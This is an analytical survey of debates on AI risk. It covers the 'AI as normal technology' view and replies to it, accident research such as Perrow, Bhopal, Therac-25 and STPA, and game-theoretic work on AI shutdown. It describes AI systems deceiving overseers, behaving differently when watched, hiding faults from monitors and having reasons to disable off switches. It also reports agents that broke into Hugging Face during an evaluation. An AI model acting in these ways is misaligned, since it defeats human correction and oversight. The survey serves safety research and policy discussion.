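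"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model often lacks the information to distinguish misuse from honest use. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not show whether the email is for marketing or for phishing (stealing passwords through fake messages). Training the model to refuse would block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. The paper would put the main defences against phishing where the attack arrives, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, the main defence would be screening people who order dangerous materials.

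Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. In the usual story, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do it. They instead imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they say, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone let such a system make important decisions.

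The deceptive system that Bostrom described would not make that mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Here they contradict the previous section's argument most directly. Their argument depends on detection keeping pace with deception as both improve, and nobody has shown whether it will.

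### The comparison with jet aircraft

In a May 2024 post on X, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared worrying about how to control AI much smarter than people to worrying in 1925 about airliners that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at close to the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made those aircraft safe before the turbojet existed. Twin-engine jets now cross oceans very safely, and in his view making them safe took decades of careful refinement and no magic recipe.

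The history of those jets supports him. American regulators long kept most two-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. After engines had become much more reliable, regulators began allowing 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to earn trust in much the same way.

But the comparison with jet engines leaves out two possible differences. An AI system might behave better during a trial because it detects that regulators are watching, and an AI disaster might leave no one to investigate it. LeCun's point about timing seems stronger than his point about safety alone, since it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it will work. That was a better reason for patience in 2024 than it is now that companies have capable agents to study.

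### Resilience against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting who can have powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it in favour of resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling, so they expect that enforcing the limits would require increasingly intrusive measures.

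They also think nonproliferation would be dangerous if it worked. When many products rely on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to study the models' safety. And if someone stole the weights anyway, a society that had relied on keeping them secret would have few other defences.

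They therefore think drastic measures would do harm if AI turns out to be normal. The main dangers, including surveillance, exploitation and the erosion of democracy, would then come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. Giving a few companies or governments control over the technology would make those dangers worse. They admit that openness, conversely, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend policies that would help in both cases, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems. They would also cautiously promote open models while staying ready to change course.

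A government that regretted its openness could restrict future models but could not recall those already released. This form of resilience therefore rules out one of the four kinds of shutdown in advance.

### The AI Futures Project's replies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. In the summer of 2025, it responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in a post titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, eventually producing systems so capable that present judgements about what AI cannot do will no longer apply.

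The group argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful ones. While hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for sepsis, one study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures include anyone who used AI at all, even a doctor who asked it for a second opinion but still made the decision. The group's other argument seems stronger. The users who matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company faces few obstacles to using its own models for research.

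The group disputes the idea of speed limits by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in months. It argues that self-driving cars probably took two decades because AI learns inefficiently from data, and that this could improve. The comparison overstates human efficiency, because a teenager already has some 16 years' experience of the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor had also said that the automation of AI research would increase gradually. The group agrees, but adds that a continuous increase can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Everest. Better learning would not remove every limit, however, because some knowledge depends on slow experiments, such as drug trials.

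The group replies that superintelligence can be a useful concept without a precise definition. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, even though it is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is. The group also sees no reason why the limit of ability in forecasting or persuasion should be at the human level. The best human forecasters have improved greatly since the 1980s, so anyone who declared in 1980 that the limit had been reached would have been wrong.

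Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, responded that this misreads them. They do not think biology fixes human ability. People improve as their tools, including AI, improve, so the fair comparison is between AI and trained people who use it. This clarification is reasonable, but it makes AI's superiority harder to detect. In chess, as they say, a person working with a program can do little better than defer to it. If the same happened in forecasting, a person using a program would score the same as the program alone, even though the person contributed nothing.

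The guide argues that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". It says that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, which could not remove them by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, because they buy time, but thinks they would fail against something much more capable. It compares them to a good password, which protects people from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. It also points out that spy agencies have excellent computer security and still need to know whether their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment. The underlying disagreement is whether the external limits would stay out of an AI system's reach once it could deceive people, find flaws in software and influence institutions.

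The group also objects to leaving out military AI, because the US military buys from the same companies that make civilian models. It still calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", and both sides support transparency rules and incident reporting.

### What they have said in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would affect jobs slowly. But he thought that its risks could emerge without warning, even to its developers, and that this might justify extraordinary regulation.

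Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, answered by setting out three features that make an intervention more extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm before there is clear evidence, it restricts people other than those who cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. They do not rule out such measures, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they ask for.

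"AI as Normal Technology" makes a mainly practical objection to restricting access to advanced AI, which is that the restrictions would not achieve much. Nuclear nonproliferation is partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The paper argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. To hold back dangerous capabilities for longer, a government would have to restrict open models, perhaps published research, and conceivably the movement of researchers. The paper cites the American government's past attempt to limit encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

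Kapoor and Narayanan's best case for resilience is computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were painful, with teenagers once bringing down major websites, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are now at real risk. They also accept that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because attackers need not wait for organisations to change their habits. A delay of a few months might therefore be useful, and they agree that early testing by governments could give defenders time to prepare.

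"AI as Normal Technology" openly acknowledges the weakness of its own proposal. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the paper describes the American federal government as bad at all of this. In the United States, at least, the choice is therefore between a policy that is hard to enforce and one that the government has so far failed to carry out.

In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He said he was not very worried about this. The guide had argued more confidently that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence because the external bottlenecks would remain. An August 2026 essay, which Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* as part of their work, reported early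 evidence that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, but two case studies are limited evidence about a field that is changing this quickly.

Kapoor and Narayanan gave their fullest recent statement on safety in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. They present their position as a middle ground between the computer security and AI safety communities. They write that the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have intensified concerns about AI safety, and that the AI safety community has largely treated these incidents as a crisis for alignment.

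### Predictions and the record

The prediction of slow economic change has held up so far. Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson found average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation. This counts against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment by 2026. It is much weaker evidence against the view of the AI Futures Project, which expects the great change to come from AI self-improvement, possibly as late as the mid-2030s.

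The predictions about forecasting and persuasion are harder to score. Narayanan and Kapoor limited the persuasion prediction to getting people to act against their own interests. They discounted an experiment in which subjects gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give willingly. By that standard, an AI system could raise far more money than a professional fundraiser without refuting the prediction. In a decisive test, the AI would have to persuade people to do something they would seriously regret, and researchers have good ethical reasons not to run such a test.

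The record on early correction is worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. They expected misbehaviour in minor settings to bring immediate shutdown and redesign, but OpenAI's agents were probing Hugging Face in May, two months before the main attack, and the company missed the signs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the risks of AI came mainly from its deployment, but the agents were taking part in an internal evaluation at the time, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. They could reply that an agent with tools and a route to the internet is effectively deployed, but then the hospital in the example would need its controls before the audit began.

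Ordinary accountability did start to work afterwards. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) record in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that by November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating. They object to the phrase "rogue agents" because it draws attention away from the decisions of the company's managers, which investigators of any other industrial accident would examine.

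## The view from system safety and accident research

Accident researchers have long studied the kind of management decisions Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to examine. Many think the contrast between an AI catastrophe and an "ordinary" failure is misleading, because the worst industrial accidents were very different from the Note7 fires.

In December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and the reaction sent poison gas over the city while people slept, killing several thousand. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the tank cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare tower to burn it. The company had shut down the refrigeration months earlier, the flare tower was out of use until a piece of pipe was replaced, and the scrubber could not neutralise so much gas. Any one of these conditions might have been tolerable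 alone.

Nobody could recall the gas that leaked at Bhopal, so engineers have already had to think about accidents that are fast, large and irreversible. On this view, an AI catastrophe would probably come from the way a company's software, staff, managers and regulators worked together, and the AI system's aims would be only part of the explanation. But Bhopal was one city, and people elsewhere could investigate the accident, so the industrial record cannot show that system safety methods would work against civilisational-scale harm.

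### Complexity and coupling

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators concluded that it had closed. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Their actions were reasonable given what they could see.

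Perrow thought two properties made such accidents likely. A system has interactive complexity if its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling if one event quickly leads to the next, with little time to notice and correct a mistake. Perrow argued that in a system with both, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, whatever safety devices people add. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, though they may be rare.

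A system can have one property without the other. For each combination, the table gives one of Perrow's examples and an AI agent that would belong in the same category.

| Interactions | Coupling | Perrow's example | Comparable AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Loose | Post office | Drafts letters that a clerk checks and posts |
| Simple | Tight | Dam | Blocks a bank card as soon as a payment breaks a fixed rule |
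| Complex | Loose | University | Explores research ideas and reports to a scientist each week |
| Complex | Tight | Nuclear power plant | Works with other agents to change a company's live software |

An agent's position therefore depends on the job people give it, although agents tend towards the last row. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) relays an argument by the researcher Matthijs Maas that AI is prone to normal accidents because it is opaque and fast, and because its designers are racing one another and have other goals besides safety. Brian Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) adds that companies are putting agents into systems that were already complex. But calling an agent "complex and tightly coupled" proves little by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular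 AI deployment has to explain which interactions would cause the trouble.

Perrow also saw a dilemma for the people in charge, because unexpected interactions require staff on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires a rehearsed response from the centre. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a trade-off in which decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, and centralising it does the reverse. A company with hundreds of agents would face this choice when designing its off switch. One central switch would be quick, but a false alarm would halt all the company's work. Separate switches in each department would contain a false alarm, but perhaps nobody would notice a problem that crossed departments.

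Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is hard to test because he gave no date by which one should happen. He also did not apply it to Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which he concluded involved serious managerial failures and were not inevitable, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) makes a similar point about Three Mile Island itself, where staff had spent years handling minor anomalies with workarounds that gradually became standard practice. Good technology was not enough to prevent some of the worst accidents on record, but better management might have been.

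Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" that each cost millions to billions of dollars but fall far short of a national catastrophe. This forecast is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to Yudkowsky and Soares's, but Jackson thinks the accidents will keep happening even if people take precautions.

### Organisations that seldom have disasters

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley asked why some organisations run dangerous systems for years with so few disasters. They studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid, which they called high-reliability organisations. People in these organisations treat small errors as possible signs of something worse, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do. On an American aircraft carrier, even a junior member of the deck crew who sees a danger can halt flight operations.

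The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) applied this work to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. He argued that more powerful technology magnifies mistakes, so the people and the AI system must together function as a high-reliability organisation wherever the stakes are high. It follows that a company would have to give fairly junior staff the authority to stop an agent, and not punish them for false alarms.

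The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the high-reliability theory to do better, but he found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order to take off, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters. The alarm system itself created the danger, as Perrow would have predicted, but an officer drove onto the runway and stopped the aircraft in time, which gives the high-reliability theory some support too.

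AI companies lack some of the advantages the Berkeley researchers found. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with aircraft that change slowly, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Companies that use AI may be further behind. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five firms said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

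### Why a second copy makes a poor backup

Engineers often protect a system by duplicating a part, which works well if the two parts fail independently. The European rocket Ariane 5 had two identical navigation computers when it first flew in 1996. About 37 seconds after ignition, a number grew too large for the software to handle, and the backup computer shut down. The main computer, which ran the same software on the same data, shut down 72 milliseconds later, and the rocket was lost.

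This was a common-cause failure, and a simple model shows how much a shared flaw matters. If each of two devices fails with probability *p* when someone needs it, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability *p*². Now suppose that a fraction β of each device's failures come from a shared cause. The chance that both fail is then roughly

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If each device fails once in 100 times, two devices that fail independently would both fail once in 10,000 times. If only a tenth of the failures have a cause that disables both devices, they both fail about once in 925 times. A third device hardly helps, because the chance of a shared failure stays the same however many devices there are. If nearly all failures share a cause, a backup adds almost no protection.

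For two copies of an AI model, β depends on the kind of mistake. Models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so copies given the same question can give different answers, and a majority vote can remove some errors. But if training left the model with a false belief or an unwanted aim, every copy has it, and a company that uses one copy to check another's work may miss the resulting errors. A later update can also introduce a shared flaw. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

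*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes another way agents can fail together, "strong coupling", in which they trust one another so much that they follow each other into harmful behaviour. Using different designs, the usual remedy, is less effective than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. AI models from different companies may similarly share flaws because they learn from much of the same text.

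### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, later developed a different account of accidents. Engineers had usually traced an accident through a chain of broken parts. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) emphasises that accidents can happen when no component has failed, so making each part more reliable will not always make the system safer. In Leveson's account, safety means keeping a system within certain limits, and an accident happens when the people and devices responsible fail to do so. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) notes that a safety problem is then by definition a loss of control, though in a much broader sense than AI researchers usually mean.

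Her basic unit is the control loop, in which a controller (a person, a committee or a program) gives commands to a process and gets feedback about it. The controller also has a process model, a set of beliefs about what the process is doing. If those beliefs are wrong, even a careful and competent controller can give a disastrous command.

Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25, a Canadian machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of their injuries. The machine could send a weak beam of electrons into the patient, or aim a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. The danger was that it might fire the strong beam without the target in place.

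That happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within a few seconds. The machine was still adjusting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the software did not fully register the change. The strong beam hit the patient directly. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that he had received too small a dose. The operator was used to frequent, harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The intercom and the camera in the treatment room were not working that day. The patient died five months later.

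The software error was not the only cause, since an earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same error and hurt nobody. The Therac-20 had separate hardware that blocked the beam if the settings did not match. The manufacturer left this hardware out of the Therac-25 because it trusted the software. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the manufacturer suspected a faulty switch, modified the machine and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. At Tyler, the hospital's physicist worked out what had happened by practising the edit with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, but by then the machine had overdosed a second patient there.

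Correcting that error would not have prevented the last overdose, in Washington State, which came from a different one. Leveson points instead to missing controls. The machine gave the operator false feedback about the dose and had no independent means of blocking the beam, and the manufacturer and the regulator were slow to learn from reports. A manufacturer could have corrected any of these without knowing which software error would come next.

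### Working through a stop command

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. For each command, they ask what would happen if nobody gave it, if someone gave it when it was unsafe, if it came at the wrong time, or if it lasted too long or not long enough. Finally, they look for what could cause each of the unsafe cases they found.

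The hospital agent from the previous section, which orders medicines, can serve as an example. The losses to prevent are patients going without a drug or receiving the wrong one. The command is "stop the agent", and the pharmacist gives it.

| How the command goes wrong | What could happen | One possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent keeps ordering the wrong strength of a drug | The pharmacist and the IT department each assume that the other is watching |
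| Given when unsafe | Ordering stops during a shortage, with nothing to replace it | After an earlier scare, staff stop the agent whenever an order looks unusual |
| Given too late | The wrong drug has already reached the wards | The alert sits in a queue, and the pharmacist needs a manager's approval |
| Stopped too soon: the stop ends early | The agent restarts and repeats the mistake | Managers want the service back before anyone has found the fault |

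Each row leads to a requirement. One named person on every shift should have the duty and the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone. Stopping it should automatically start the simple rule that reorders each drug when stocks run low. Nobody should restart it until someone has written down what went wrong. The analysts would also consider a correct stop command that has no effect, perhaps because another program restarts anything that stops. The agent doesn't resist in any of these cases, but even an obedient agent could cause a disaster because of the way the hospital had arranged to stop it.

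Two recent papers apply the method to AI companies. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent that a developer uses internally. They list ways the command to end a run could go wrong: it could be missing, unnecessary, too early or too late. They leave the last category, commands that stop too soon or last too long, blank, presumably because they treat ending a run as instantaneous. Simon Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, considers shutting down a whole deployment, which lasts for some time, and includes the danger of keeping it off longer than necessary. He gives an example of a delay with a commercial cause, in which the safety team sees the problem but lacks the authority to overrule research managers who want to finish urgent work.

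### What the method finds at AI companies

Mylius reports that AI companies' published safety frameworks described expert workshops, discussions and forecasts, but no systematic way of listing hazards. He thinks STPA would be affordable. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used it to study the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though people trying out the method made that judgement in hindsight.

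Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to model a typical developer. Those documents describe someone with authority to expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. They also mention a power to pause or restrict a model, but they don't specify who holds it. Monitoring was another weakness. Checks on an agent's work often happen after it has finished, so a warning might arrive after a reviewer has accepted the agent's code.

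They also describe a form of common-cause failure in which no machine breaks. The same managers set the agent's permissions, the rules for reviewing its code and the threshold for monitoring alerts. Under pressure to move faster, they may relax all three a little at a time, with a sensible reason for each change. The company would think it had three independent safeguards while all three were weakening together.

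These are possible problems, and Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed any of them in practice. A company may well have someone in charge of pausing a model but not publish the fact. The analysts also relied on a language model to suggest about 250 ways things could go wrong, which people then checked. The missing names still matter, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company could stop its own agent in an emergency, and the company could tell them with little effort.

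### Who decides what "safe" means

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, has done much to bring Leveson's work into the debate about AI. His chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons from that work and treats an AI system as the technology together with the people and institutions around it. His paper *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises that year's International AI Safety Report for concentrating on model outputs. Dobbe distinguishes safety from reliability. A highly accurate facial recognition system can do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority, while pilots can safely use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong because they can also rely on training and live measurements.

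Dobbe also applies Leveson's "curse of flexibility". A bridge can only be so long before it collapses, but software has no such physical limit, so people keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should do. General-purpose models take this to an extreme. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since nobody can call software safe without knowing where people will use it. He also concludes that many safety-critical organisations should choose something simpler. That is good advice for a hospital, but it helps less with a model that is already available to millions of people for uses nobody can list.

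Dobbe and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which re-examines an influential 2016 list of technical safety problems. The list classified accidents by the stage of the design process that went wrong. Raji and Dobbe match three of the problems with real cases and look for what the technical descriptions leave out.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing their meanings. For example, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but some developers have used the term for claims about models in general.

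Khlaaf and Myers West take their model of good practice from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI developers instead promise to avoid "catastrophe" without giving a figure or saying exactly what would count. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of extinction and of an arms race with China has let companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Meanwhile, they say, armed forces are adopting unreliable models that could kill civilians now.

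The part of this charge about definitions is persuasive. ISO/IEC's definition of safety depends on what a society will tolerate, and a company that sets its own limit is judging its own work. This is a reason to distrust the companies' assurances, but it has no bearing on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The charge also fits badly with Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build superintelligence, whatever level of risk a company might choose. Whether concern about extinction takes attention away from present harm is an empirical question. The two concerns could compete less than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, since a regulator with the power to inspect military AI would help address both.

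### A process that plans against its controller

People who fear advanced AI can accept nearly all of this and still think it misses the main danger. Engineers developed these methods for valves, aircraft and medical machines, none of which makes plans. The methods also depend on analysts being able to list the hazards, and a system more capable than the analysts might find a hazard they had not listed and conceal it. Once the physicist at Tyler knew which keys to press, he could reproduce the Therac-25's fault at will, but a system trying to hide a fault might not repeat it while anyone was looking.

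False feedback would also be worse from a deceptive agent, which could show its overseers exactly what they expected to see, whereas the Therac-25 showed the wrong dose by accident. Carlucci and colleagues point out that even without deception, a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation of its code tends to check the code against that explanation instead of judging it independently. They acknowledge that another of their methods, which studies how normal variations in everyday work combine, would no longer be valid if an agent strategically adapted to avoid monitoring. Barrett and colleagues leave alignment out of their analysis and say it is an open question whether their framework can be used for artificial general intelligence.

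Security engineers have an answer to part of this, because they assume an opponent from the start. They decide which states the system must never enter and restrict access so that nobody can easily bring those states about, rather than trying to predict every attack. The hospital agent's spending limit is a control of this kind. Leveson and William Young extended STPA to security on this principle, and Barrett and colleagues say that the method works equally well for security losses. STPA's definition of a hazard already refers to the worst conditions the system might meet, and an opponent can be thought of as someone who tries to create them.

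A scheming agent might still look for one weakness that defeats several safeguards. Engineers have to identify what those safeguards have in common, including any computer or person the agent could influence, and they need feedback that does not come from the agent. These requirements are demanding, but banks and armed forces already try to meet them against human opponents. Those institutions can usually recover from a break-in, however, while the argument about a single attempt assumes that recovery would be impossible.

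## Would an AI system have reason to resist shutdown?

People who think advanced AI is a different kind of hazard usually expect a capable system to have a reason to resist shutdown, whatever its task. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this speculative and would rely on controls that work regardless of a system's aims. The question matters less to accident researchers, because even an obedient system can cause a disaster if nobody gives the stop command in time.

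The theoretical work on this question is mostly about stopping a run, the easiest of the four kinds of shutdown. It often describes AI systems as wanting or preferring things, but this can be shorthand for how the systems behave. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley says that a game-playing program acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent, and his arguments require only that AI systems act as if they want things in this way.

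### A system that is off cannot reach its goal

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine does not need a survival instinct to have a reason to keep itself running. Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises Omohundro's argument that even a robot indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would prevent it from achieving its goal.

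Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012. He claimed that certain intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. Survival is the usual example, and money is another.

The thesis is about what would be useful to a system, but a useful action can take more time or effort than it is worth. For example, a coffee robot that spent the morning blocking access to its power socket would deliver the coffee late. The thesis also doesn't establish what a system would do if it had several goals, including obeying its owner.

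### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied this problem in a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*. Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown by the people responsible for a system. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible system would:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
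- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes

Thornley states a narrower problem of designing a system that (1) shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause a button press, and (3) otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third condition matters because a system that did nothing would satisfy the first two. If safe systems were useless, developers might build useful ones that nobody could shut down.

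MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is safe to shut down only because it has no information about shutdown and no way to interfere with it. Present-day examples like this can make the problem look easier than it is. Thornley is concerned with systems that have information about the shutdown button and can affect it.

One early idea was to adjust a system's goal to compensate it for being switched off, so that it would gain nothing by staying on. If the compensation is too small, the system still has a reason to resist shutdown, and if it is too large, the system has a reason to get itself switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares and his co-authors could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no reason to interfere with the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

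### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues at Berkeley wanted to give a robot a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their off-switch game, the robot aims to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth

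0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

A person who knows the true value will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot does better by letting her control the switch, because it learns from her decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is the best choice whenever the person decides correctly and the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

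Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, she will sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The robot would do better by ignoring the person only if she were nearly as unreliable as a coin toss.

However, the robot in this example is quite unsure. The table uses the same two values, +10 and −20, for a more confident robot.

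| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of waiting | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its action's value to a person has nothing to learn from whether she would switch it off. Waiting for her decision is as good as acting if she never makes a mistake and worse if she ever does, so any doubt about her judgement gives the robot a reason to disable the switch. Sometimes that would be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

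A robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn what it needed elsewhere might disable its off switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

Later papers generalized the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that if the person is fallible, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not always enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Ryan Carey's finding that a robot with mistaken beliefs about a person's values or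 rationality can resist correction even in a framework designed to prevent this.

### Neth's objection

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that even a low rate of human error can remove an AI's reason to defer to a person. In its example, a robot assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob treats every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely to be what the booking is worth to her, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. There is a 90 per cent chance that she wants the hotel, and if she does, it is worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, provided that her answer is always right. If she answers wrongly about 1.2 per cent of the time, asking is no better than booking without asking. Above that rate, Rob does better to book without asking, or to ask and then ignore the answer.

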